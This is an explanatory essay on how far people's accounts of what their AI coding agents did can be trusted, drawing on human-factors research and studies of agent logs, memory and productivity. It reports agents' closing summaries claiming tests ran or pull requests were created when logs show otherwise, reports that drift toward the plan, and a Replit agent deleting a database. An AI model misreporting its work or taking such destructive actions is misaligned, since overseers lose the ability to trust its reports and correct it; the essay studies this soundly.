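# How reliable are people's accounts of what their AI tools did?

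## What an operator's account is and what would make it reliable

An operator is the person who sets an AI tool to work, works alongside it and answers for the result. An operator's account is what that person later says about what the tool did, why it did it, who did which part of the job and how much the tool helped. Operators give these accounts in messages to colleagues, in surveys, in incident reports and in meetings with managers who are deciding whether to buy more of the tool. Often nobody else was watching, and the account is the only description of the tool's behaviour that other people hear.

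Since at least the 1950s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, have distinguished the work people imagine from the work that gets done. AI tools complicate the question of how far to believe people's descriptions of their own work. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line, does part of the job and then writes its own summary. The operator therefore describes work they only partly did.

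### One account, four kinds of claim

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Later a colleague asks how it went, and the developer answers:

> It found the bug and changed two files, and the tests pass. It also rewrote the settings because it got confused. It saved me a day.

Those two sentences contain four kinds of claim, and different evidence bears on each.

| Kind of claim | In the example | Records that could check it |
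|---|---|---|
| What the tool did | "changed two files", "the tests pass", "it rewrote the settings" | The log of the agent's steps; the files' version history; a fresh run of the tests |
| Who did which part | "It found the bug" | The full transcript, including the developer's own messages |
| Why the tool acted as it did | "because it got confused" | The instructions and files the agent had at that point; repeat runs with one of them changed |
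| How much the tool helped | "It saved me a day" | Timings of comparable jobs with and without the tool |

Claims about what the tool did are the easiest to check, but "changed two files" is ambiguous, because the colleague cannot tell whether the settings file is one of the two or a third. The phrase also implies that the agent changed nothing else, and checking that means reading the whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' own summaries with logs of what the agents did. It counts a negative claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported only if no log entry touches that file. A log that keeps only the agent's commands cannot confirm "the tests pass", because it shows that the agent ran the tests but leaves out the result. Even a pass means little if the agent edited the tests first.

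Checking a claim against a log still takes judgement. Where simple matching rules could not settle a claim, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported it. They then coded 99 of those claims by hand and found support for 36, whereas the model had found support for 66, so they drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

"It found the bug" is a claim about who did what. Suppose the developer pasted in an error message and typed "I think it's the date parsing", and the agent then opened the date-parsing file and corrected a line. A log of only the agent's steps would show it going straight to the right place, which looks like skill. The transcript would also show the developer's hint. But if the developer got the hint from a colleague in the corridor and reworded it, no record would show where it came from.

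"Because it got confused" is only one possible explanation for why an agent rewrote the settings. A file of standing instructions may have told it to tidy them, or a test may have kept failing until a setting changed. A log records circumstances from which someone could infer the cause, but not the cause itself. A better check is to remove the standing instruction, run the task again several times, and see whether the agent still rewrites the settings. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't establish the cause, because the answer is more generated text, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point to earlier work in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

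The remaining claim, that the agent saved a day, can't be checked against the records alone because it depends on how long the work would have taken without the agent. Timestamps show how long the session with the agent lasted, but the other figure is only the developer's estimate unless someone has timed similar jobs done both ways. It is also unclear whether the estimate allows for the time the developer will spend restoring the settings.

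### The account, the self-report, the log and the observer

Several descriptions of that afternoon could exist. The action log is a record of the agent's steps that the surrounding software, not the agent, writes as the agent works. The self-report is the agent's own summary, usually its closing message. An outside observer, who sat beside the developer or watched a recording of the screen, could report on the whole session, including the moments when the developer looked away or approved a change without reading it. The observer might not know what the developer was trying to achieve.

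The operator's account can draw on any of these, and the colleague usually cannot tell which. The developer may have watched the tests run, or may have read "all tests pass" in the agent's closing message and repeated it. A repeated message like this is a relayed claim, a statement the operator took from the self-report without checking. Relayed claims are often true, but they add no evidence to the self-report. If a manager sees that a relayed claim agrees with the agent's summary, the manager still has only one source.

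### Accuracy, completeness and candour

Here, a reliable account is accurate, complete and candid. It is accurate if its claims match what happened. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change what the listener does with it, so completeness depends on the listener. A colleague about to merge the code needs to hear about the settings, but a manager comparing the prices of two tools may not. An account is candid if the operator says what they believe and withholds nothing they know to matter.

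An account can have one of these without the others. *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a page of short reports in the European air traffic safety magazine HindSight, includes two hospital examples. In one, Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, describes how doctors, usually anaesthetists, ventilate patients during cardiac arrest. Observational data show that they almost always deliver too much air. When asked, they know that this harms patients, but they do not intend to do it, do not know that they are doing it, and do not ordinarily recognise it afterwards, so their accounts are candid but wrong.

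Craig McIlhenny, a surgeon, describes the opposite case, in which people know what they do but don't report it. A supervisor from a distant site tends to write an operating theatre's laser safety policy once, when the hospital buys the laser. Staff work around the policy where it does not fit, but when the supervisor visits, they say that everyone follows it to the letter.

The developer's account of the bug fix could fail in less obvious ways. If the agent also deleted a failing test and the developer never noticed, the account may be accurate and candid but omit what the colleague most needs to know. If the developer approved the settings change with one careless keypress, "it rewrote the settings" is true but not candid. These failures call for different remedies. A promise that nobody will be punished might encourage people in the laser theatre to speak more openly, but it would not help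 the anaesthetists, who have nothing to confess.

### Why safety research depends on such accounts

The fullest case for listening to operators comes from a school of safety research called Safety-II. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, explains that the older approach, Safety-I, looks for the causes of failures in order to remove them, while Safety-II asks why things go right and tries to make sure they go right again. He complains that organisations must often explain failed work but almost never successful work. Shorrock (2019), in *Whose Work is it Anyway?*, makes the same point with a diagram in which accidents and incidents, which investigators study in depth, make up less than 0.0001% of commercial aviation and 10 to 20% of healthcare, and he labels routine performance "not well understood, generally ignored".

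The bug fix is routine in this sense. Nothing crashed, so no investigator will pull the log. Anyone who wants to know how developers and agents normally work together will have to ask developers, which is roughly what Safety-II recommends. Hollnagel urges safety managers to leave their desks and go to the people who do the work. A later issue of HindSight goes further and says that learning from everyday work should mostly be done by and with those people.

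The advice rests on a distinction between work as imagined and work as done, which Hollnagel traces to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Work as imagined is what people assume, explicitly or not, about how work should be done, while work as done is how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. The two can differ greatly. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* found 43 interlinked functions in the work of giving medicine by infusion at a veterinary hospital, where the written procedure had seven tasks.

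Hollnagel's full definition of work as done is "(descriptions of) how something is actually done", so it includes accounts of work, which are what need checking. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist at the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, separates accounts from the work itself. In a 2016 post whose opening Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) reproduces, he lists four varieties of work: as imagined, as prescribed in rules and procedures, as disclosed, and as done. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, defines work as disclosed as what people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves. He expects it to differ from work as done, partly because people lack knowledge of the work, find its details hard to put into words, or fear the consequences of telling.

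An operator's account is work as disclosed, but researchers can easily mistake it for work as done. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, a study of how two hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs around surgery, used interviews with eight professionals in each hospital to describe work as done. In Shorrock's terms, those interviews were work as disclosed. Petersson, Määttä and colleagues (2026) keep the two apart in *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*. They class their interviews mainly as work as disclosed and look for work as done in meetings they observed. Their fieldwork also shows why researchers often settle for interviews, since nine of the 16 people they invited agreed to talk, but only two of the seven working groups they approached let them watch.

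Shorrock (2020) argues in *Proxies for work-as-done* that nearly every attempt to understand work uses stand-ins for it. The stand-ins listed in Shorrock (2024), *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes*, include work as observed, work as measured and work as disclosed. The observer's report is work as observed, the action log is work as measured, and the developer's account is work as disclosed. The agent's self-report has no obvious place on the list, which was drawn up for human work. It resembles disclosure, except that it comes from the tool.

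### The argument for believing the operator

People who rely on an operator's account seldom say why. Spelled out, their reasoning runs like this:

1. The operator saw what the tool did.
2. The operator remembers it, including who did what.
3. The operator can explain it.
4. The operator reports it candidly.

Therefore the operator's account is good evidence of what the tool did, why it did it, who did which part and how much it helped.

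Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false for a given operator at a given time, even if it sounds like common sense. The developer may have been away while the agent worked, or may later remember the agent's idea as their own. Explaining what a tool did is also a separate skill from observing it. Trained pilots experience automation surprises, in which the aircraft's automation does something they did not expect, and users of AI tools build folk theories, informal explanations pieced together from experience and hearsay. A developer whose manager is counting AI-assisted fixes also has a reason to slant the account.

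The premises matter to different degrees for different claims. "Changed two files" requires the developer to have seen and remembered the edits, but not to understand the agent. "Because it got confused" depends almost entirely on the developer's ability to explain the agent's behavior, however well they observed it. "It saved me a day" also depends on an estimate of how long the job would have taken without the agent, which a developer could get wrong even if they saw, remembered, understood and candidly reported everything it did. People therefore usually draw a broader conclusion than the premises support, and a single verdict on the whole account will be wrong about some part of it.

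A false premise does not make the account false either. The developer who relayed the agent's summary without looking at the test results may well have told the colleague the truth. But the colleague's reason for believing it, that the developer had seen what happened, was mistaken.

The strongest reason to believe the operator is that they know the goal and the setting, which no log records fully. A log can show that the agent changed a line in the settings file at 3:14, but not that the team had agreed to leave that file alone until a release was out, that the bug mattered because one customer was threatening to leave, or that the fix will have to be undone in a month. Someone with only the log could reconstruct every step and still not know whether the job had gone well. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams write more generally in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done* that the people who do the work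 understand it precisely and in detail, and that their priorities come from the goals they are responsible for.

That defence applies to people who do the work, and with an agent it is no longer obvious who that is. Hollnagel separates people's ideas about their own work from their ideas about other people's. When a plan for one's own work doesn't match reality, the mismatch is usually easy to repair, since the person is there when it appears and can adjust either. He thinks it is practically impossible to predict or describe how work will unfold when others do it at another time and place. He was writing about managers and the staff they plan for, but a developer who hands over a bug and comes back to a finished fix is in the manager's position for that part of the job. The developer has direct knowledge of choosing the bug, wording the request and living with the result. How much they know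 directly about the edits in between depends on how closely they were watching.

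## How much of the tool's work the operator sees

People believe operators partly because operators were there. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, one of whom said of the finished code, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Someone can read each changed line and still not know that the agent tried two other fixes first, or that it switched off a failing test and later switched it back on. An operator who says what the tool did is making a claim about those steps as well as the result.

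### How closely operators watch

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company. The developers described four ways of overseeing an agent: setting limits in advance, planning the job with it, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing its output afterwards. Monitoring was rare. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the few who opened the log or the reasoning only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from outward signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect that developers rarely monitored the agent because they had cut their work into small pieces that it finished quickly. That explanation would weaken as people hand over longer jobs, although longer jobs also produce more to read.

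Developers talked most about reviewing the output afterwards, and how thoroughly they did it varied with the job. One developer sometimes checked an agent's additions to existing software more strictly than a colleague's, while another who only needed a demonstration was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Reviewers also used shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done and test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

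These interviews are also self-reports, in which operators describe how closely they watched the tool. People usually have a reason to overstate their diligence, especially to researchers from their own company, so operators who admit they rarely looked are easier to believe than those who say they always did.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) had four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use a coding agent called Cline to write a script that would find an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copy data out of it. All four paid close attention at the start, and three read the agent's plan carefully. Once the agent began writing and running code, two looked away from the laptop until it produced results or asked a question. A third responded to the output with the remark that became the paper's title. Immediately afterwards, the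 engineers answered questions about the code without access to it. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two could reliably summarise what the first function did.

Four people are too few to estimate a rate, and people can use a script without knowing how many functions it has. But a moderator was in the room and the questions were asked right away, both of which should have helped the participants answer accurately.

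Twelve regular users of generative AI described similar habits in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). One gave an agent a prompt, did something else and came back to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. A third looked at little of what the agent did "unless it is not working". Some had chosen not to check because the job did not matter much. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, one of them after finding that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

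An operator who looked away can later infer what they missed from the changed files or from the message on the screen when they came back.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work that message covers. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

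The researchers took the agent's final message in each session as its self-report. A language model split these messages into 20,641 separate claims. Of these, 62.7% described an action, 32.0% an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5.3% something the agent had not done. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log and counted what was left over:

> omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

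Across the 5,115 sessions with both a self-report and a log, the self-reports left out an average of 90.6% of the logged actions. The median was 94.9%.

The median session had 59 actions and the median self-report made four claims. Suppose an agent fixes a date bug in 59 actions, with 34 file reads or searches, nine edits and 16 commands. In its closing message, the agent says that it corrected the date parsing, that it updated the function that calls the parser, that all tests pass, and that it did not touch the settings file. The first two claims each match an edit, and the third matches a test run. The fourth matches no action because it is about something the agent did not do. The agent therefore mentions three of its 59 actions and leaves out 56, which gives an omission of 0.949, the same as the median for the whole collection.

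Most of those 56 actions, such as opening a file, are of no interest to anyone. But the measure gives every action the same weight, so deleting a folder counts for no more than opening a file. In the whole collection, 1,148 actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder or overwriting the shared copy of a project. That is 0.3% of all actions, or about one for every five sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no separate figure for how many of these the self-reports mention, which would matter more than the overall figure to someone relying on the summary.

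The method also limits how low omission can go, because each claim can match only one action. "I ran the tests after every change" counts as one match even if the agent ran them 12 times. With 20,641 claims for 355,942 actions, the claims could match at most 5.8% of actions across all sessions. The per-session average of 9.4% is higher because short sessions count as much as long ones, and a few claims cover a larger share of a short log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log and do not treat brevity as a fault in itself.

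They also tested how much a reader could work out from the self-report alone, which they call recoverability. A language model read only the self-report and listed the kinds of action the text implied, using six broad categories such as reading, writing and running commands. It was not supposed to add steps just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. The researchers scored its list against the log with F1, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log the list covered. The average was 0.202 and the median 0.143.

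If everything on the list was right, an F1 of 0.202 means that the list covered only about 11% of the log, not the fifth or so that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe. For the date bug, a reader who correctly listed two edits and one command would score 0.097. Even a perfect score would show only that the reader knew how many commands the agent had run, not what they were. An operator also has the original request, the changed files and whatever they happened to watch, so the score describes the self-report better than it describes the operator.

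A summary that omits much of the agent's work is also not a reliable sign that something went wrong. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written.

### When the agent departs from its plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, and operators seem to read plans more carefully than anything else the agent produces. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan with the log in 2,646 sessions. They found the longest sequence of planned steps that appears in the log in the planned order, with other steps allowed in between, and measured divergence as the share of the plan missing from that sequence. Divergence averaged 0.357. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, but this did not make developers more likely to change the agent's code later.

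The next measure, repair, shows whether the self-report looks more like the plan or more like the log:

> repair = (share of the report that fits the plan, in order) − (share of the report that fits the log, in order)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If the agent's self-report claims that it edited the file and ran the tests, both claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A report that described only the reading and the editing would score zero for repair, because it would fit the plan and the log equally well.

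Over the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions scored above zero, meaning that the self-report was closer to the plan than to the log. Scores tended to be higher the further the agent departed from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.548 between divergence and repair. When the agent followed its plan exactly, the median score was below zero, so the report was typically closer to the log.

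When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of all three records, the slope fell only from 0.771 to 0.731. This check matters because a short log has less for either the plan or the report to match, which might produce this pattern without any drift in the reports. The plans are weaker evidence, because a language model extracted them from the agents' messages. When the researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the text. The comparison also uses only the six broad categories of action, so it can show that a report follows the order of the plan but not that any statement in the report is false. The researchers suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that the agent may anchor its summary on the plan, but they say their data cannot settle which. They do not claim that agents mean to mislead.

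This is a problem for the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who judged the agent's work by its plan. The same agent writes the plan and the closing message, and the message tends to lean towards the plan when the work has departed from it. An operator who reads both but doesn't watch the work in between may mistake the agreement between them for a check on the work.

### Claims with nothing behind them

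Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared individual claims with their logs by hand. They published five.

| Claim in the self-report | What the agent did, according to the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Read files and searched the text of the tests, but never ran them | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edited files and checked their status, but never sent them to the shared copy | No |
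| "Created PR #117." | Inspected an automated test run and read some files, but never opened a request to merge code | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | Merged two versions, edited the conflicts, saved the result and sent it on | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | Posted the comment | Yes |

The first case is a problem for anyone who treats passing tests as a guarantee. The agent had searched the test files, so a quick look at the log would have shown plenty of activity involving tests. Only someone who read the commands would have noticed that none of them ran a test.

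In other unsupported claims, the agent gave a number, such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, that its log could not confirm. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's reading, the agent may well have believed it had reached these results and reported them as if it had observed them, and they do not call the claims inventions. A claim without support in the log can also be true, since the developer may have run the tests in another window.

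Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified 35.3% of the claims in the whole collection as unsupported, but they conclude nothing from this figure because it depends on a language model. The model judged the claims that their matching rules could not place, which made up 52.8% of all verdicts. When the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand, they agreed with the model on 55, while chance alone would have produced agreement on about 45. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185, far too low to trust the model's verdicts.

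According to the hand check, the model wrongly accepted 37 claims and wrongly rejected only seven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore call 35.3% a lower bound, but their sample cannot show how much higher the true figure is. The hand check's result also does not apply to self-reports in general, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, and the researchers had spread it across the model's different verdicts.

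### When the operator repeats the summary

If the developer in the first case told a colleague that the tests had passed, the developer would be repeating the tool's claim without evidence, but the colleague would probably trust it more than a line of generated text.

None of these studies measured how often operators relay an agent's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied what agents wrote, not what developers later said, and the researchers who observed or interviewed developers did not trace individual statements back to a summary. We can therefore only infer that relayed claims make up much of what operators say, based on the finding that operators often look away while the agent works and on the convenience of a closing message that already reads like an account. Relaying is probably most common for the steps in the middle of a job and least common for the result, which the operator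 can open and try. Operators may not notice that they are relaying claims, because remembering a statement is easier than remembering where it came from.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted an operator's database. The agent's message was that the data could not be restored, and the operator reportedly repeated this to others, but the data could be restored. If the reports are right, the operator was there throughout and had good reason to hope the claim was wrong. But the operator could not have learned whether a backup worked by watching the deletion, only by trying a restore. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention the Replit agent's database erasures as an example of irreversible errors, a description that doesn't fit well if the data came back. One incident can't show how often operators repeat such claims, and it is unclear from the reports what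 the operator had tried before repeating this one.

### Whether reading the log would fix it

Two results suggest that having operators read the log as well as the summary would help less than one might expect.

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, tested a tool for inspecting what agents did. Their comparison group, six computer science students and doctoral candidates, had only the raw logs and an ordinary file viewer. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one agent's work, such as which packages it installed and how it reacted when a test script first ran. Their median score was 64%, compared with 67% for the group with the tool. The tool helped more with finding the programming errors that had made two other agents fail. Its users succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with two of twelve for people with raw logs.

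The people in this study had not set the agents to work, so they lacked an operator's knowledge of the job. But unlike an operator at the end of a working day, they had time set aside for reading, no other work, and a list of questions that showed them what to look for. In one of the failures, the log itself was misleading because a tool had returned a success message for an edit that never reached the code.

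Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026). Participants found it cumbersome to check an agent's work against basic records of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. An operator using such an interface might give a more confident account that was not much more reliable.

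### What operators can say afterwards

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each do two financial tasks in Excel with an AI agent. In one task the agent changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done, as ordinary agents do. In the other they used PISTA, an agent that paused after each important change, explained it, showed the formula and let the user correct it before going on. Straight after each task, the researchers asked them to "explain what the agent did and why".

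The researchers coded each explanation for mentions of steps or results, reasons for changes, specific formulas, specific cells or values, and the agent's errors. Explanations averaged 4.38 coded segments after PISTA and 2.94 after ordinary use (p = 0.015). People talked mostly about errors after ordinary use, and said more about steps, reasons for changes and formulas after PISTA. Task success was nearly the same with the two versions of the agent, at 53% and 50%, so PISTA's users did not say more because they had more success to describe.

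This supports the idea that people who follow the work can say more about it, but it doesn't show that what they say is right. The researchers counted what people mentioned and did not check each explanation against a log. PISTA had also given its users a written reason for every step, so they may have been repeating what they had just read when they explained why the agent had done something. An account that relays 12 small claims sounds much better informed than an account that relays one.

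In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group did better on the game itself. Then, without access to their files, all the students answered questions about their own code, and their answers could be marked right or wrong.

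| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise the code they had just handed in. They predicted how the game would behave after a change as well as the others did, perhaps because anyone who has played the game can work some of that out. Balepur and colleagues also suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

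How closely students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who accepted them automatically by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored better on an earlier test of web skills, so their reviewing may not explain the whole difference. The questions covered only the code, so a student could score full marks without knowing what the agent had tried and abandoned. But it seems unlikely that people who cannot recognise the result would know the agent's steps better.

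The students had some idea of how little they knew. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups the ratings rose with the scores, accounting for about a third of the variation between students. This is evidence that operators can recognize the limits of their knowledge, and an operator who admits to not really understanding the code is probably worth believing. But the analysis pooled the two groups, so part of the link may only reflect agent users' lower ratings and scores. The students could also all have been overconfident, since the correlation shows only that those who knew more tended to be more confident.

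Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the available checks did not catch. People spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. In some cases this was because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and in others because they misread the evidence they had.

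The two findings are compatible. Students asked how well they understand their code can remember whether they wrote it, whether they read it and how hard they had to think, but a programmer asked whether an agent's code is sound has no such cues when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Operators are therefore probably better at judging how closely they looked than what they missed. A statement like "I only checked that it ran" is useful to a colleague and more reliable than "it's fine", even from the same person.

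## Remembering who did what and judging how much the tool helped

Operators usually give their accounts some time after the work is done. A colleague might ask about a bug fix a week later, or a manager might ask in a quarterly review what the team gets from its agents. By then, even a developer who watched every step has to remember what they did and what the agent did, and may also have to estimate how much time the agent saved.

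### How source memory fails

Source memory is memory of where, when and how a person encountered something. It differs from item memory, which is only knowing that the person has encountered it before. Someone who tells a friend a joke, forgetting that the friend told it to them, remembers the joke but not its source.

Psychologists' leading theory, the source monitoring framework, holds that people work out where a memory came from by examining it for clues. For a remembered sentence, these may include the look of the page, the room, or the effort of finding the right word. When the clues are faint, people go by how familiar the sentence feels or how easily it comes to mind. Producing something oneself usually helps people remember its source, but it can make them less accurate when their own material closely resembles someone else's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues,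 2026) describes an older experiment in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out the experimenter's answers, and later misattributed large proportions of the material. Chatbots seemed likely to cause the same confusion because they answer the exact question asked, in fluent text that the user can edit at once.

Zindulka and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant gave five ideas, each one to three words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. The software switched a chatbot on and off so that every participant worked in all four combinations of ideas and sentences produced with and without AI. When the chatbot was on, participants had to paste in its words and could only delete from them. When it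 was off, they could not paste anything, so the researchers knew the origin of every idea and sentence.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. They said whether they remembered each one. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the chance of a correct answer, estimated by a regression that allowed for differences between participants.

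| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

In the second row, participants almost always remembered the work but usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. They had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and they did worse than that. The third row shows the opposite error. When the chatbot had written up a participant's own idea, the participant credited the AI with part of the idea about a third of the time.

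Zindulka and colleagues conclude that working consistently, either all alone or all with AI, protects source memory, but some of that benefit may come from guessing based on the text. Participants saw the problem and the sentence but not the original idea, so someone who had forgotten where an idea came from could still guess that whoever wrote the sentence probably had the idea. That guess is right in the first and last rows and wrong in the two between, and 58% of participants said they used writing style as a clue. Operators could make the same error, because the finished work is often all they have in front of them when someone asks.

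### Remembering, guessing and confidence

To separate memory from guesswork, the researchers fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each step. Here, a participant who recognises an item either remembers its source or guesses. For ideas, the model estimated that participants recognised 86% of items and remembered the source of 39% of those. When they guessed, they chose "with AI" 43% of the time, slightly favouring themselves. For sentences, they remembered the source of 62% of the items they recognised, and 60% of their guesses were "with AI".

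If participants recognise 100 ideas, half of them the chatbot's, then by the model's estimates they remember the source of 39 and guess the other 61, getting about half of those right. They attribute nearly 70 correctly, but about 30 of those are lucky guesses. An operator who correctly says whose idea something was may also have guessed.

The model fits the data imperfectly. A version that treated ideas and sentences together failed, so the researchers modelled them separately, but even then the model did not reproduce how answers varied together. They advise reading the estimates as averages over many items. The model also gives each person a single set of values across all four combinations, so it cannot confirm that mixing AI and unaided work caused the steep drop seen in the regression, although the researchers describe the model as validating their results.

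Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence about an idea's source was 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up the chatbot's idea, though they were right only 38% of the time in the second case. In that case, they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who claim an idea as their own seem less able to judge their own accuracy than the students in Balepur and colleagues' study, who could tell roughly how well they understood their code.

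### From one sentence to a long job

Zindulka and colleagues studied short texts that people wrote in one session with a small chatbot, without access to their chat history. They say that coding and cases where AI makes decisions on its own remain to be studied, and they expect memory to be worse when AI makes the decisions. Memory could also be better for some of the work, since a developer who asked for a fix and got 600 new lines is unlikely to think later that they wrote them.

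People probably have more trouble remembering who supplied the idea. A developer who typed "I think it's the date parsing" and let the agent make the edit was like the participants in the third row, who had the idea and let the AI carry it out. If the developer later says "It found the bug", that may be an honest mistake that gives the agent too much credit. If the agent had suggested the date parsing and the developer had made the edit, the more likely mistake would be "I found it".

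The experiment compared working with AI to working alone, so it cannot show that AI confuses people about who did what more than a human partner would. Psychologists have found people unknowingly claiming one another's ideas after brainstorming together. Unlike an AI tool, though, a human partner remembers the meeting and can dispute a false claim.

### Describing the division of labour in general

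Researchers also ask operators broader questions, such as whether they work with AI or hand the work over to it. Anthropic (2025) had its Claude model conduct 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. About 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, in which the AI collaborates with the person on a task, and 35% described it as automation, in which the AI does the task directly. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

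The difference doesn't necessarily mean that people overestimate how much they collaborate with AI. The interviewees were not the people whose conversations Anthropic had analysed, and some of them may mainly use other companies' tools. The interview percentages also count participants, while the log percentages count tasks. Suppose a translator has ten conversations with AI in a week. In six she asks for a quick translation, and in four she spends hours working through a difficult contract. She would be right to say that she mostly collaborates with AI, and a count of her conversations would correctly show 60% automation.

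The logs also don't show what users do after copying out the text, so a job can look fully handed over even if the user spent an hour rewriting the result. The log figure also depends on when Anthropic looked and whose conversations it had. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the automation share in Anthropic's first analysis as 43%. By January 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the split was about even, with augmentation slightly ahead. Like users' own accounts, these figures depend on judgement, because researchers used Claude to sort the conversations.

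Self-presentation may still account for some of the gap. Among the general workforce interviewees, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, which gives people a motive to play down its role, and all of them knew that an AI was interviewing them. Anthropic's post lists this among several possible explanations, but later calls the difference a "gap between perception and practice", which is a stronger claim than the comparison can support. Settling the question would take interviews and logs from the same people, sorted by the same definitions.

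### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared people's beliefs about how much AI helped them with measurements of its effect on their work. The study comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and METR knew of no other like it when it reviewed the evidence in 2026. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects they maintained. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

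The researchers measured the change in completion time:

> change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to a regression that corrected for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%. After months of using the tools on their own projects, they still estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

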